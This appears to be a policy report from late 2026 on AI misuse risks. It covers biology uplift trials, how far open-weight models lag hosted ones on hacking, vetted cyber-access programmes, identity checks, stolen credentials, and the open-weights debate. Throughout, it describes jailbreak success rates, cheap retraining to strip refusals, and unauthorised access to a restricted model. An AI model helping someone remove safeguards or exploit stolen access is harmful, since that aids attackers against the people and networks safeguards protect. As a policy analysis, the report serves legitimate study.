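Conclusions about biological weapons depend mostly on tests, which leave wide uncertainty. Access without safeguards is easy to get with open-weight models and harder with the best hosted ones, whose filters concentrate on this subject. AISI reported in December 2025 that leading models outperformed experts with doctorates at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. But AISI measured what the models know and can advise, not what an untrained person could achieve with them.

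The assessments by OpenAI and Thinking Machines described earlier found that releasing their own open-weight models would add little or nothing in biology. But both companies compared their models with other AI models, so they did not measure how much all the available models together add for somebody who would otherwise have only books and the internet.

A randomised trial by the research group Active Site, published in February 2026, tested whether AI models help novices carry out laboratory tasks. All 153 participants could use the internet, and about half could also use AI models. Only 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. People with AI got somewhat further on several individual tasks, so a modest benefit is possible. The trial took place in mid-2025, and the models have improved greatly since.

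The harm premise is the hardest to test. Turning good advice into a weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill that a model cannot supply, which is a reason to expect unrestricted models to have small effects. But the damage from an attack could be so large that even a small effect would matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that unrestricted models raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. That would mean 100 more deaths a year on average, but nobody could detect the change from past events. The published assessments are too few and too indirect to provide a basis for real estimates.

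### How far open-weight models trail the best hosted ones

A safeguard on a hosted model can keep an ability from attackers only until they can get it elsewhere. The most obvious alternative is an open-weight model, so it matters a great deal how long open-weight models take to catch up with hosted ones.

To measure how far an open-weight model lags behind leading hosted models, evaluators usually find the earliest leading hosted model that did about as well in tests and count the months between the two releases. AISI made this comparison for hacking, using 70 short tasks with five attempts at each, and simulated networks where the models had to carry out a whole attack.

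On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex from February. In the simulated networks, it only got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI is less confident in the second comparison because it used fewer simulations than tasks. A model can also stall in a simulation because it fails to follow a long plan, even if it is able to hack the next machine.

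The research group Epoch AI measures general ability instead. It combines results from many benchmarks into a single score and works out how long open-weight models take to match hosted ones. In October 2025, it put the average lag at about three months.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking, open-weight models released from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
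| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, combined score from many benchmarks | About 3 months |
| AISI, December 2025 | General ability, data from other organisations | 4–8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated attacks on networks | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2, more than 7 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |

The hacking estimates all come from AISI, so they can be compared with each other, and they suggest that the lag is shrinking. Epoch AI's shorter figure does not contradict them, because an open-weight model can match a hosted one on most benchmarks, especially popular ones that developers train for, and still fall behind on long and unusual tasks.

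Results for a single model can differ just as much from task to task. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, cites an independent evaluation in which a Kimi model from late January 2026 was competitive on structured security tasks with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, hosted models only one or two months older. But the Kimi model was worse at discovering and exploiting flaws, so its lag there must have been longer.

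Kimi K3 was just as uneven in the joint test by CAISI and AISI described earlier. It never succeeded at the browser attacks that the strongest hosted models completed about half the time. K3 had not yet caught up on that ability, so how many months it lagged was still unknown.

Sudden progress by the hosted models makes the estimates less reliable as forecasts. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company. AISI reports that a later version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a harder simulation in 3 of 10. Two months after the first success, GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through. AISI warns that its figure of four to seven months does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat such jumps. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 later completed a simulated network attack, which suggests that at least part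 of April's progress reached open-weight models within the year.

### How long a safeguard buys

AISI describes the lag between hosted and open-weight models as giving defenders who can use the best hosted models time to prepare. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model should match GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability between about mid-March and mid-June 2027. Until then, attackers who want that ability have to get past OpenAI's safeguards. After that, anyone with enough computing power will be able to download and run a model that has it, without facing those safeguards.

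The real period could be longer or shorter. An open-weight model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra would probably be too large for a home computer, so some attackers would have to wait until smaller models caught up. Others may find a jailbreak or get the credentials of a customer with looser restrictions, and the safeguard delays them only until they do.

How much a few months helps defenders depends on the harm. Software makers can do a lot in that time. According to Martin's report on the annual review, large companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, fixed more than a thousand in one month. A flaw that only the newest models can find is harmless to a customer who installs the repair before an equally good open-weight model arrives. But a hospital that runs equipment its manufacturer no longer updates will be just as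 exposed after those months as before.

A delay of four to seven months is short for biology, because developing vaccines or improving controls on laboratory materials can take years. To allow time for that work, a safeguard would have to remain effective through several generations of open-weight models. That could happen if the developers of those models kept dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but the delay would then come more from their restraint than from the safeguards on hosted models. For sexual images, the safeguards on hosted models stopped providing a delay several years ago.

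## Checking and limiting who may use the strongest hosted models

A hosted model's safeguards delay attackers by months, but this delay depends on keeping attackers away from the model, or at least from its less restricted versions. AI providers and cloud companies try to do this by checking customers, offering some models only to selected users, and making stolen access less useful. The table shows which routes each measure mainly affects. None of these measures affects a model that attackers run on their own machines.

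| Measure | Route it mainly affects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on customers | Misused accounts, especially large pools of them | A thief uses an identity that has already passed |
| Fuller access for vetted defenders | Misused accounts, because everyone else can keep stricter safeguards | Vetted customers' credentials become more valuable to steal |
| Release to a few organisations first | Every route through the hosted model | Leaks become likelier as more people join |
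| Short-lived credentials | Stolen and resold access | An attacker inside the victim's systems may be able to get new ones |
| Spending limits and alerts on unusual use | Stolen and resold access | Small-scale use stays below them |
| Sharing abuse signals between companies | Accounts spread over several providers | Companies can share only what they have noticed |

### Vetted access for security work

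Safeguards that obstruct attackers also obstruct defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates. A provider that knows who its customers are can keep strict settings for the public and relax them for security professionals. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI is moving in this direction, putting less emphasis on restricting what models do and more on verifying who uses them.

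OpenAI began offering automated identity checks for individual defenders in February 2026. In April, its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. A month later, its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access. Vetted users on the middle level could get help with tasks such as analysing malware, but the safeguards still blocked credential theft and attacks on other people's systems.

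In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers for vetted users. Daybreak Blue removes the cybersecurity filters from an ordinary model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. OpenAI tested how often the models would carry out advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% in Daybreak Blue, whereas GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

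Removing the filters made almost no difference for these requests because refusal training still stopped nearly all of them. For this kind of work, an attacker would gain a great deal from stealing a Red account but little from stealing a Blue one. The test is OpenAI's own, and it counts answers, not successful attacks. GPT-5.6-Cyber also did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on another test, of finding and reporting software flaws.

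Anthropic has had three tiers since October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives these conditions:

| Tier | Intended users | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams and independent researchers | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Testers who attack systems with permission | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
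| Specialized Access | Testers of power grids, flight systems and payments between banks | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their registration details, and those applying for the upper two tiers must state that they do background checks on staff. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI says its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

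### Release to a few organisations first

A provider can also temporarily withhold a model from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave organisations that maintain critical software early access to Claude Mythos Preview. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the programme began with about 50 organisations and that its partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

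*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat, including an Anthropic contractor, gained unauthorised access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. According to Bloomberg, they had not used the model for attacks but still had access when it published the story. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

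David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access through the first 40 or so companies, so a leak was bound to happen. He also said China must already have broken in, but he was guessing from how easily the Discord group had done it.

Limits on the number of users reduce this risk without removing it. Anthropic's Red Team Access allows up to 75 users per organisation, so if 200 organisations each reached that limit, 15,000 people could use the model. If one user in 1,000 misused their access or lost control of it each year, there would be 15 incidents a year. A provider would need to detect such incidents quickly, and the Discord group's continued access suggests that it may not.

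Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that OpenAI slowed the development of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out dangerous hacking abilities. Axios went further and wrote that Astra had "reached" critical abilities. The public has since been able to use versions of Astra with cyber safeguards switched on.

### The American measures of June 2026

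Governments can also influence who gets a model and when. In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Early access could let officials test a model and warn the operators of important systems before attackers can open an account or steal a key.

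On 12 June the US government applied export controls to two models Anthropic had already released. According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the directive required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied, although the directive did not require a general shutdown.

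A provider that doesn't know its users' nationality has few other ways to obey such an order. With an API, it may not know who the users are. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's analysis, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation and advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality.

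The restrictions affected some defenders more than others. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that some early testers, including Cisco, could still use the preview version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access. By 27 June the government was letting Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, 19 days after withdrawing them.

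OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare describes these interventions as a licensing system in practice, regardless of what the order says. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, so outsiders cannot easily judge how it works.

Nationality is a poor test of whether someone is an attacker. A foreign spy using a key stolen from an American retailer would look like an American customer. The staff of the EU agency would fail the test even though they defend networks. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that security leaders complain the limits disadvantage defenders. Nobody has published evidence that attacks fell during the 19 days, which was probably too short a period to show an effect.

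### The case for identity checks

Some providers already ask certain users for proof of identity. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that a policy due to take effect on 8 July will let Anthropic request a passport or driving licence and a selfie. The company said the policy would affect only a small group of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, and would give them a way to appeal. The policy therefore does little about attackers whom Anthropic has not noticed.

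Providers could instead check everyone who wants to use their strongest models. Many attackers open their own accounts. The argument for checks is that they would keep some of these attackers out and make others easier to identify, that those kept out would get less help elsewhere, and that this would justify the burden on honest customers.

Published cases leave little doubt that attackers open accounts, but it is less certain how many attackers an identity check would stop, because they can borrow, buy or forge identities. If an identity good enough to pass cost $50, a company that wanted 5,000 accounts would have to spend $250,000, while a spy who needed one account would spend only $50. Identity checks should therefore work best against mass registration and worst against a well-funded group that needs few accounts.

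A thief with a stolen credential avoids the check. Checks can still help against people who open their own accounts, but they may also push some of them to buy stolen access, and the companies it was stolen from would then receive the bills. A person with a genuine identity can also have bad intentions. The Discord group reportedly included a real contractor, and a member of the Changsha hacking group was applying for a job at a real security company.

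A scammer loses little by switching from a hosted model to an open-weight one, but someone attacking a well-protected network loses more. Identity checks therefore make most sense for hosted models that can do things no downloadable model can yet do, and for versions with fewer safeguards. Requiring a passport for every chatbot account would burden far more people and probably prevent little additional harm.

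Vetting can also shut out defenders, particularly small ones. OpenAI has argued that deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves is neither practical nor appropriate, and it wants objective criteria that it can apply automatically. Anthropic's rules show how difficult that is. A freelance tester can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. It also needs separate approval to use the model for clients.

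These rules should make it harder to pose as a testing firm, but an honest new firm would fail them too. Its staff may turn to a modified open-weight model, which has no checks. A small business with no security staff would gain nothing from applying, though it could hire a firm that has access. Any requirement that keeps out fake companies will also exclude some real ones, but shorter waiting times and help for new firms would reduce the problem.

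Identity checks also reduce users' privacy. Under its new policy, Anthropic may ask for a template of a user's face, and if the template leaks, the user can't change their face as they could a password. SC Media notes that Persona, which runs the checks, has been criticized for how long it keeps data and for its ties to the investor Peter Thiel.

The provider's records of their work may matter more to vetted defenders. Anthropic requires nearly everyone in its programme to accept data retention. OpenAI has warned that customers whose requests it cannot see may face limits on its more permissive models. A tester's requests can describe flaws that a client has not yet repaired, so these records would be valuable to a thief. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, which should help large customers more than freelancers.

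### Evidence that attackers switch routes

The operator of the chikungunya platform and the Zhipu employees, both described earlier, moved to models with looser safeguards. Critics of checks on hosted models often argue that other attackers will do the same. But switching looks more common than it is, because attackers who give up leave no trace. Nobody has published the share of banned or rejected users who found an equally good model.

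Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) covers break-ins to cloud accounts in general, not specifically those involving AI. It found that attackers entered through weak or missing credentials in 47.1% of incidents in the first half of 2025 and 27.2% in the second half. Over the same period, entry through flaws in customers' software rose from 2.9% to 44.5%. Google thinks its stronger protections for credentials may have pushed attackers towards this more difficult route.

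The same percentages could arise even if no attacker switched methods. Suppose there were 100 incidents in the first half of the year, 47 through weak credentials and 3 through software flaws. If the number through software flaws rose to 78 and nothing else changed, there would be 175 incidents, 45% of them through software flaws and 27% through the same 47 credential break-ins. Attackers may have also begun exploiting serious flaws in popular software after those flaws became public.

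A second set of figures in Google's report also weakens the case that better protection of credentials has driven attackers in general away from them. Mandiant's investigations in the second half of 2025 covered several cloud companies and other online services. Attackers got in through identity problems, such as stolen logins or employees tricked over the phone, in 83% of these cases, and through software flaws in only 2%. The two sets of figures cover different cases, so they don't contradict each other.

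A measure that makes most attackers switch to a weaker model can still be useful, because their attacks may then fail more often.

### Protecting credentials and limiting their use

Someone who steals a vetted customer's credentials can get past identity checks, so providers are starting to require these customers to protect their credentials. OpenAI announced that individual Daybreak users would need hardware security keys from 1 September 2026. A hardware security key is a small physical device that works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page can't capture anything useful from it. The device does not protect an API key that a company's software sends automatically.

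Anthropic requires customers with Defense Access to replace such API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December they can no longer use long-lived keys. It recommends a system in which the customer's software proves its identity and receives a temporary credential, so there is no permanent key for a programmer to publish by accident.

Replacing keys every week would have stopped the ShinyHunters affiliates from using one stolen key for three weeks. It would not have prevented the largest bills, because some victims lost more than $100,000 in a day. Temporary credentials give a thief less time to use them, but someone who controls the victim's gateway can keep sending requests through it as the gateway renews its access.

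A spending limit caps the loss even if nobody notices the theft. The Polish taxi-dispatch company's $13,946 bill built up over 90 minutes, or about $155 a minute. A $500 limit that took effect immediately would have stopped the requests after a little over three minutes. An alert is slower because somebody has to read it and act. If that took an hour, the company would have lost about $9,300. But a firm limit can cut off a legitimate business on its busiest day, so some customers will set theirs too high to help much.

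Google Cloud recommends alerts for sudden increases in the number of requests. These alerts should catch resellers more often than intruders who use a stolen key sparingly.

Companies can catch more misuse if they tell each other what they see, especially when attackers spread their accounts over several providers. For example, a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan propaganda account. Sharing also helps with leaked keys. GitHub scans public code for them and notifies many of the companies that issued them, though attackers sometimes find the keys first.

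When providers share warnings about customers, they can also spread mistakes. If several providers acted on one company's wrong suspicion, an honest customer could lose access to all the strongest models. Identity checks would make this worse, because the customer couldn't start again under another name. Providers could reduce the risk by treating a shared signal as a reason to investigate, not as proof. They have published individual successes but no figures on how many shared signals were correct.

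### Who pays for hijacked use

Cloud contracts generally make customers responsible for what happens under their accounts, even if somebody else did it. Amazon's standard agreement has long included such a clause, with an exception where Amazon's own breach caused the problem. A cloud company can waive the charges, but victims often have to ask. Sugue notes that Google's investigations covered several cloud and AI companies, so the losses are not confined to one provider's customers. There are no public figures on how often companies waive these bills or how much of each they forgive.

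American law treats stolen credit cards differently. It limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, so banks have a strong reason to block suspicious payments. The security researcher Ross Anderson made a similar point about cash machines in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong. Anderson argued that British banks became careless as a result and suffered more fraud, although they spent more on security.

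The argument for making cloud companies bear more of the loss is strongest where they could have prevented it most easily. Some victims in Google's November report had never activated the AI services that attackers used. A cloud company could require new proof of identity before switching on an expensive service for the first time, or pause an account that suddenly spends 100 times its usual amount. The argument is weaker when a customer publishes a working key.

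If cloud companies paid for everything, customers would have less reason to protect their keys. Some might sell their own access and claim it was stolen. Splitting the loss would avoid much of this. If the customer paid for hijacked use only up to ten times its normal monthly bill, a firm that usually spent $200 would pay at most $2,000. On the $82,314 bill mentioned earlier, the cloud company would lose the other $80,314, so it would have good reason to call the customer when spending reached $2,000.

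Waiving a bill also costs the cloud company less than paying it would cost the victim, because the price includes a profit. Even so, a company that had to absorb these charges would probably set lower default limits and question new customers more. Some honest businesses would face delays and interruptions, and the company might raise prices to cover the remaining losses.

Such a rule would mainly reduce expensive thefts, and therefore the supply of cheap access that resellers depend on. It would give cloud companies little reason to look for an intruder who adds a few dollars to a victim's bill while using the model to break into someone else's network.

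## The dispute over publishing model weights

Identity checks, bans and spending limits do not work on a model that attackers run themselves. Some people therefore want developers or governments to hold back the weights of the most dangerous models. The dispute intensified in July 2026, after reports that American officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July the chipmaker Nvidia published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), with 24 other signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

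More than 230 companies and organisations have since signed, according to *Responsibility follows control*, a blog post on dri.es by a supporter of open weights. In his view, both sides accept that publishing weights can be risky. They disagree about how serious the danger must be before a developer should keep a model private, and about whether such limits would make people safer or chiefly give a few big companies more control over AI.

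### The argument for restricting release

The case for keeping some weights private needs five premises:

1. Nobody can undo publication.
2. Users will remove the model's refusals.
3. The released model adds to the harm attackers can do.
4. Restricting release would leave attackers with less access.
5. The benefits lost would be smaller than the harm prevented.

Hardly anyone disputes that publication is permanent. The signatories of Nvidia's letter accept that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". They could object that permanence matters little because a model that looks dangerous today will be obsolete in a year or two. That argument is partly true for hacking but not for image generators, and a model's information about a virus stays useful after a better model appears.

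Recent tests support the premise about refusals, suggesting that private models are much safer than open-weight ones even though hosted models can also be jailbroken. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 for Anthropic. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the tests, and other attacks might have worked better on Claude. An attacker can also retrain GLM-5.3 to remove its refusals, which Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, estimates would cost about $1,200. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data could make the premise matter less for biology, but probably not for hacking.

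### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Whether a released model adds to harm depends on its marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the extent to which open models increase the risk from deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technology, such as web search. It recommends assessing marginal risk in six steps: naming the threat and the likely attackers, describing the existing risk, describing the existing defences, looking for evidence of added risk, considering how easily defenders could adapt, and stating the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

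Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found that six had left steps incomplete. They concluded that these six were not enough, on their own, to show that open models had made misuse worse, but stressed that the gaps did not make the studies wrong.

The answer can change completely with the baseline, as GLM-5.3 shows. Vonk reports results from two Anthropic tests. In one, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. The other had 100 tasks involving open-source software, and the table uses its results to compare three baselines.

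| What attackers would use otherwise | What it offers | What GLM-5.3 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Descriptions of known flaws and some ready-made attack code | Some complete attacks, built without the user's help |
| The previous open-weight model, GLM-5.2 | Success on none of the 100 tasks | Success on 4% of them |
| Stolen access to Claude Mythos Preview | Success on 6% of the tasks, if its safeguards don't intervene | No extra ability, but weaker refusals and no monitoring |

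Open-weight models appear to add a lot to what an attacker could do with web search alone. One of Anthropic's researchers had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. But the researcher knew what to ask for and how to check the result, so a beginner might have achieved much less.

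GLM-5.3 gives attackers no more ability than stolen access to Mythos would have. The differences between the two models' scores are small enough to be due to chance. But anyone can download GLM-5.3 and keep it, whereas very few people could have stolen access to Mythos, and Anthropic could have cut them off.

The right baseline depends on who is deciding. A developer considering a single release should compare the model with everything attackers can already get, including stolen access. A government writing a rule for all releases should not treat existing open-weight models as fixed, because the rule will affect which ones exist. Otherwise, small additions could accumulate, as Wallace and colleagues warned.

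Official assessments can support either side of the dispute. In July, CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. People who want to restrict the release of weights can cite the first finding, and their opponents can cite the second.

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for sexual images made without consent. They knew of no malicious users who had successfully automated searches for flaws with open models, and they assumed defenders would continue to have better access to the latest tools. Their judgement about software flaws now looks out of date, because the NCSC found in November 2026 that cheap open models have helped to lower the cost of attacks.

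Evidence about individual models is still limited. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published its weights. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but the period is short, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

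### Whether restrictions would reduce attackers' access

The premise that restrictions would reduce access is probably weakest for hacking. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for faster AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users, and he agrees.

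Most of the leading open-weight models are also Chinese, so an American or European ban on publishing would not remove them. A ban on using them would do even less to prevent misuse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in the company's *Our position on open-weights models* that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so stopping those businesses from using Chinese models would not affect misuse.

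Supporters of restrictions can reply that governments should act before anyone publishes the weights. Few organisations can train a leading model, and all of them need large numbers of advanced chips. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) also argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

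A restriction can also be useful even if it only delays access. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, which gave its partners about five months to look for flaws before GLM-5.3 reached a similar level. But this worked only because nobody else published an equally good model sooner. Once one developer has published such a model, withholding another of similar ability achieves very little.

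### What openness is worth

The signatories of Nvidia's letter argue that defenders need access to models as capable as the ones attackers use. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used an open-weight model after American models declined to help it. A security team that runs its own model also doesn't have to send details of an unrepaired flaw to another company.

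Researchers need the weights to study how models work inside and to test new safeguards. AISI, which warns about the risks of open weights, uses them in its own safety research. A downloaded model also stays the same, so other scientists can repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire hosted models. Kapoor and colleagues add that safeguards on hosted models make some research impossible, such as a study that simulated online behavior, including toxic comments. But they note that weights alone are not enough to answer questions about the training data, which developers often keep secret.

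For countries without leading laboratories, the main benefit of open weights is that nobody can withdraw a model once they have downloaded it. The EU's cybersecurity agency lost access to Mythos in June 2026 because of an American order, which could not have happened if the agency had a copy on its own computers. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the American security think tank CNAS, treats access to open weights as a question of national sovereignty. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, in the Journal of Democracy, makes a similar case for activists under authoritarian governments, who have good reason not to want a company to hold records of what they ask.

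Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Kapoor and colleagues agree that open models let more people decide what a model may do, but doubt that open weights would reduce concentration among chipmakers.

Those who favour restrictions reply that most of these benefits don't depend on the most dangerous models. A hospital that summarises patients' notes on its own computers doesn't need a model that can break into a browser. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". A rule that covered only a few models would therefore leave most users unaffected.

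The loss would fall mainly on security teams, who need the same abilities as attackers. Vetted access to hosted models could replace part of that loss, but it excludes some small firms and can depend on another country's government. Biology is different because few people outside specialised laboratories need detailed help with dangerous viruses. Amodei also expects attackers to have a greater advantage there, since a capable model might quickly help someone make a weapon, while a vaccine takes years to produce and distribute. No published estimate weighs the benefits of open weights against the harm, but the premise that the harm is greater is plausible for biology and doubtful for hacking.

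### Who wants what

Companies that publish weights have commercial reasons as well as principled ones. Nvidia sells chips for running models, so it gains if more organisations run their own. Z.ai gains users who might otherwise pay an American company. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Mythos and argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too. Axios reports that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find software flaws.

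Google and OpenAI publish the weights of some models but offer their strongest ones only as hosted services. Neither was among the first signatories of Nvidia's letter, but both signed within days, which left Anthropic as the only leading laboratory that had declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). OpenAI's support has limits, however, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that three weeks later its president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best available.

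Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model. Amodei denies wanting to ban open-weight models and supports mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He disagrees with the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks tests should settle such questions. Masnick (2026) is unconvinced. In the full headline of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, he accuses the company of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". Anthropic would gain if its free competitors faced more obstacles, though Amodei says protecting American AI companies has never been his goal.

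Safety researchers mostly want rules about when developers may publish model weights. Özcan, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, calls each new release "another uncontrolled experiment on the public" but thinks openness and safety can be compatible. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of policy in several countries, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding how to release an advanced model. It recommends choosing among several levels of openness based on a rigorous risk assessment.

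Government security bodies have mainly measured the risk and told organisations to prepare for it. AISI calls the misuse risk from releasing highly capable hacking models "persistent and irreversible", but it also describes benefits of release and has not called for a ban.

### The law in December 2026

Many legal frameworks don't yet treat open-weight models differently from others, as the law firm Cooley notes in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026). The EU's AI Act is an exception. It exempts developers from preparing technical documents for regulators and business customers if they release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and basic information about it. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

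The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not they publish the weights. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common way to estimate this total is to multiply the number of weights used for each token by the number of training tokens, then by six. Inkling uses 41 billion weights per token and was trained on about 44 trillion tokens, so its estimated total is roughly 1.1 × 10^25, slightly above the threshold.

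These rules fit open-weight models imperfectly. The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a dangerous model, but a recall would not reach private copies. People who remove a model's refusals also usually avoid the developers' duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who changes a model generally counts as its developer only if the change takes more than a third of the computing used for the original training, and retraining that costs $1,200 takes far less. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) also finds gaps in how European rules handle the hacking risks of open weights.

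No US federal law places a general restriction on publishing model weights. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models and gather evidence. It considered the existing evidence too weak to justify restrictions but did not rule out future ones. President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the report in January 2025, and his administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged companies to publish weights.

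American policy in 2026 has been less consistent. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in July the administration supported open-weight models while accusing the Chinese company Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's work. Officials also considered sanctions and trade bans against Chinese open-weight models but backed off for now, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

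The voluntary testing framework excludes open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* cites a Bloomberg report that officials told American companies their Chinese rivals' open models would not have to be tested. The government may therefore test hosted models but not downloadable ones, even though only hosted models can be corrected after release.

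In Congress, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, introduced in March, would exempt fully open-source models from its disclosure rules, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 8094* (2026). The word "fully" could exclude many open-weight models from this exemption, because their developers keep the training data and code secret. By contrast, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would create federal oversight of the development and deployment of the most advanced AI.

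Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, including Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, that would let the government block dangerous models. Another of the three, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. A block on an open-weight model would have to come before its weights are published. None of these bills is law.

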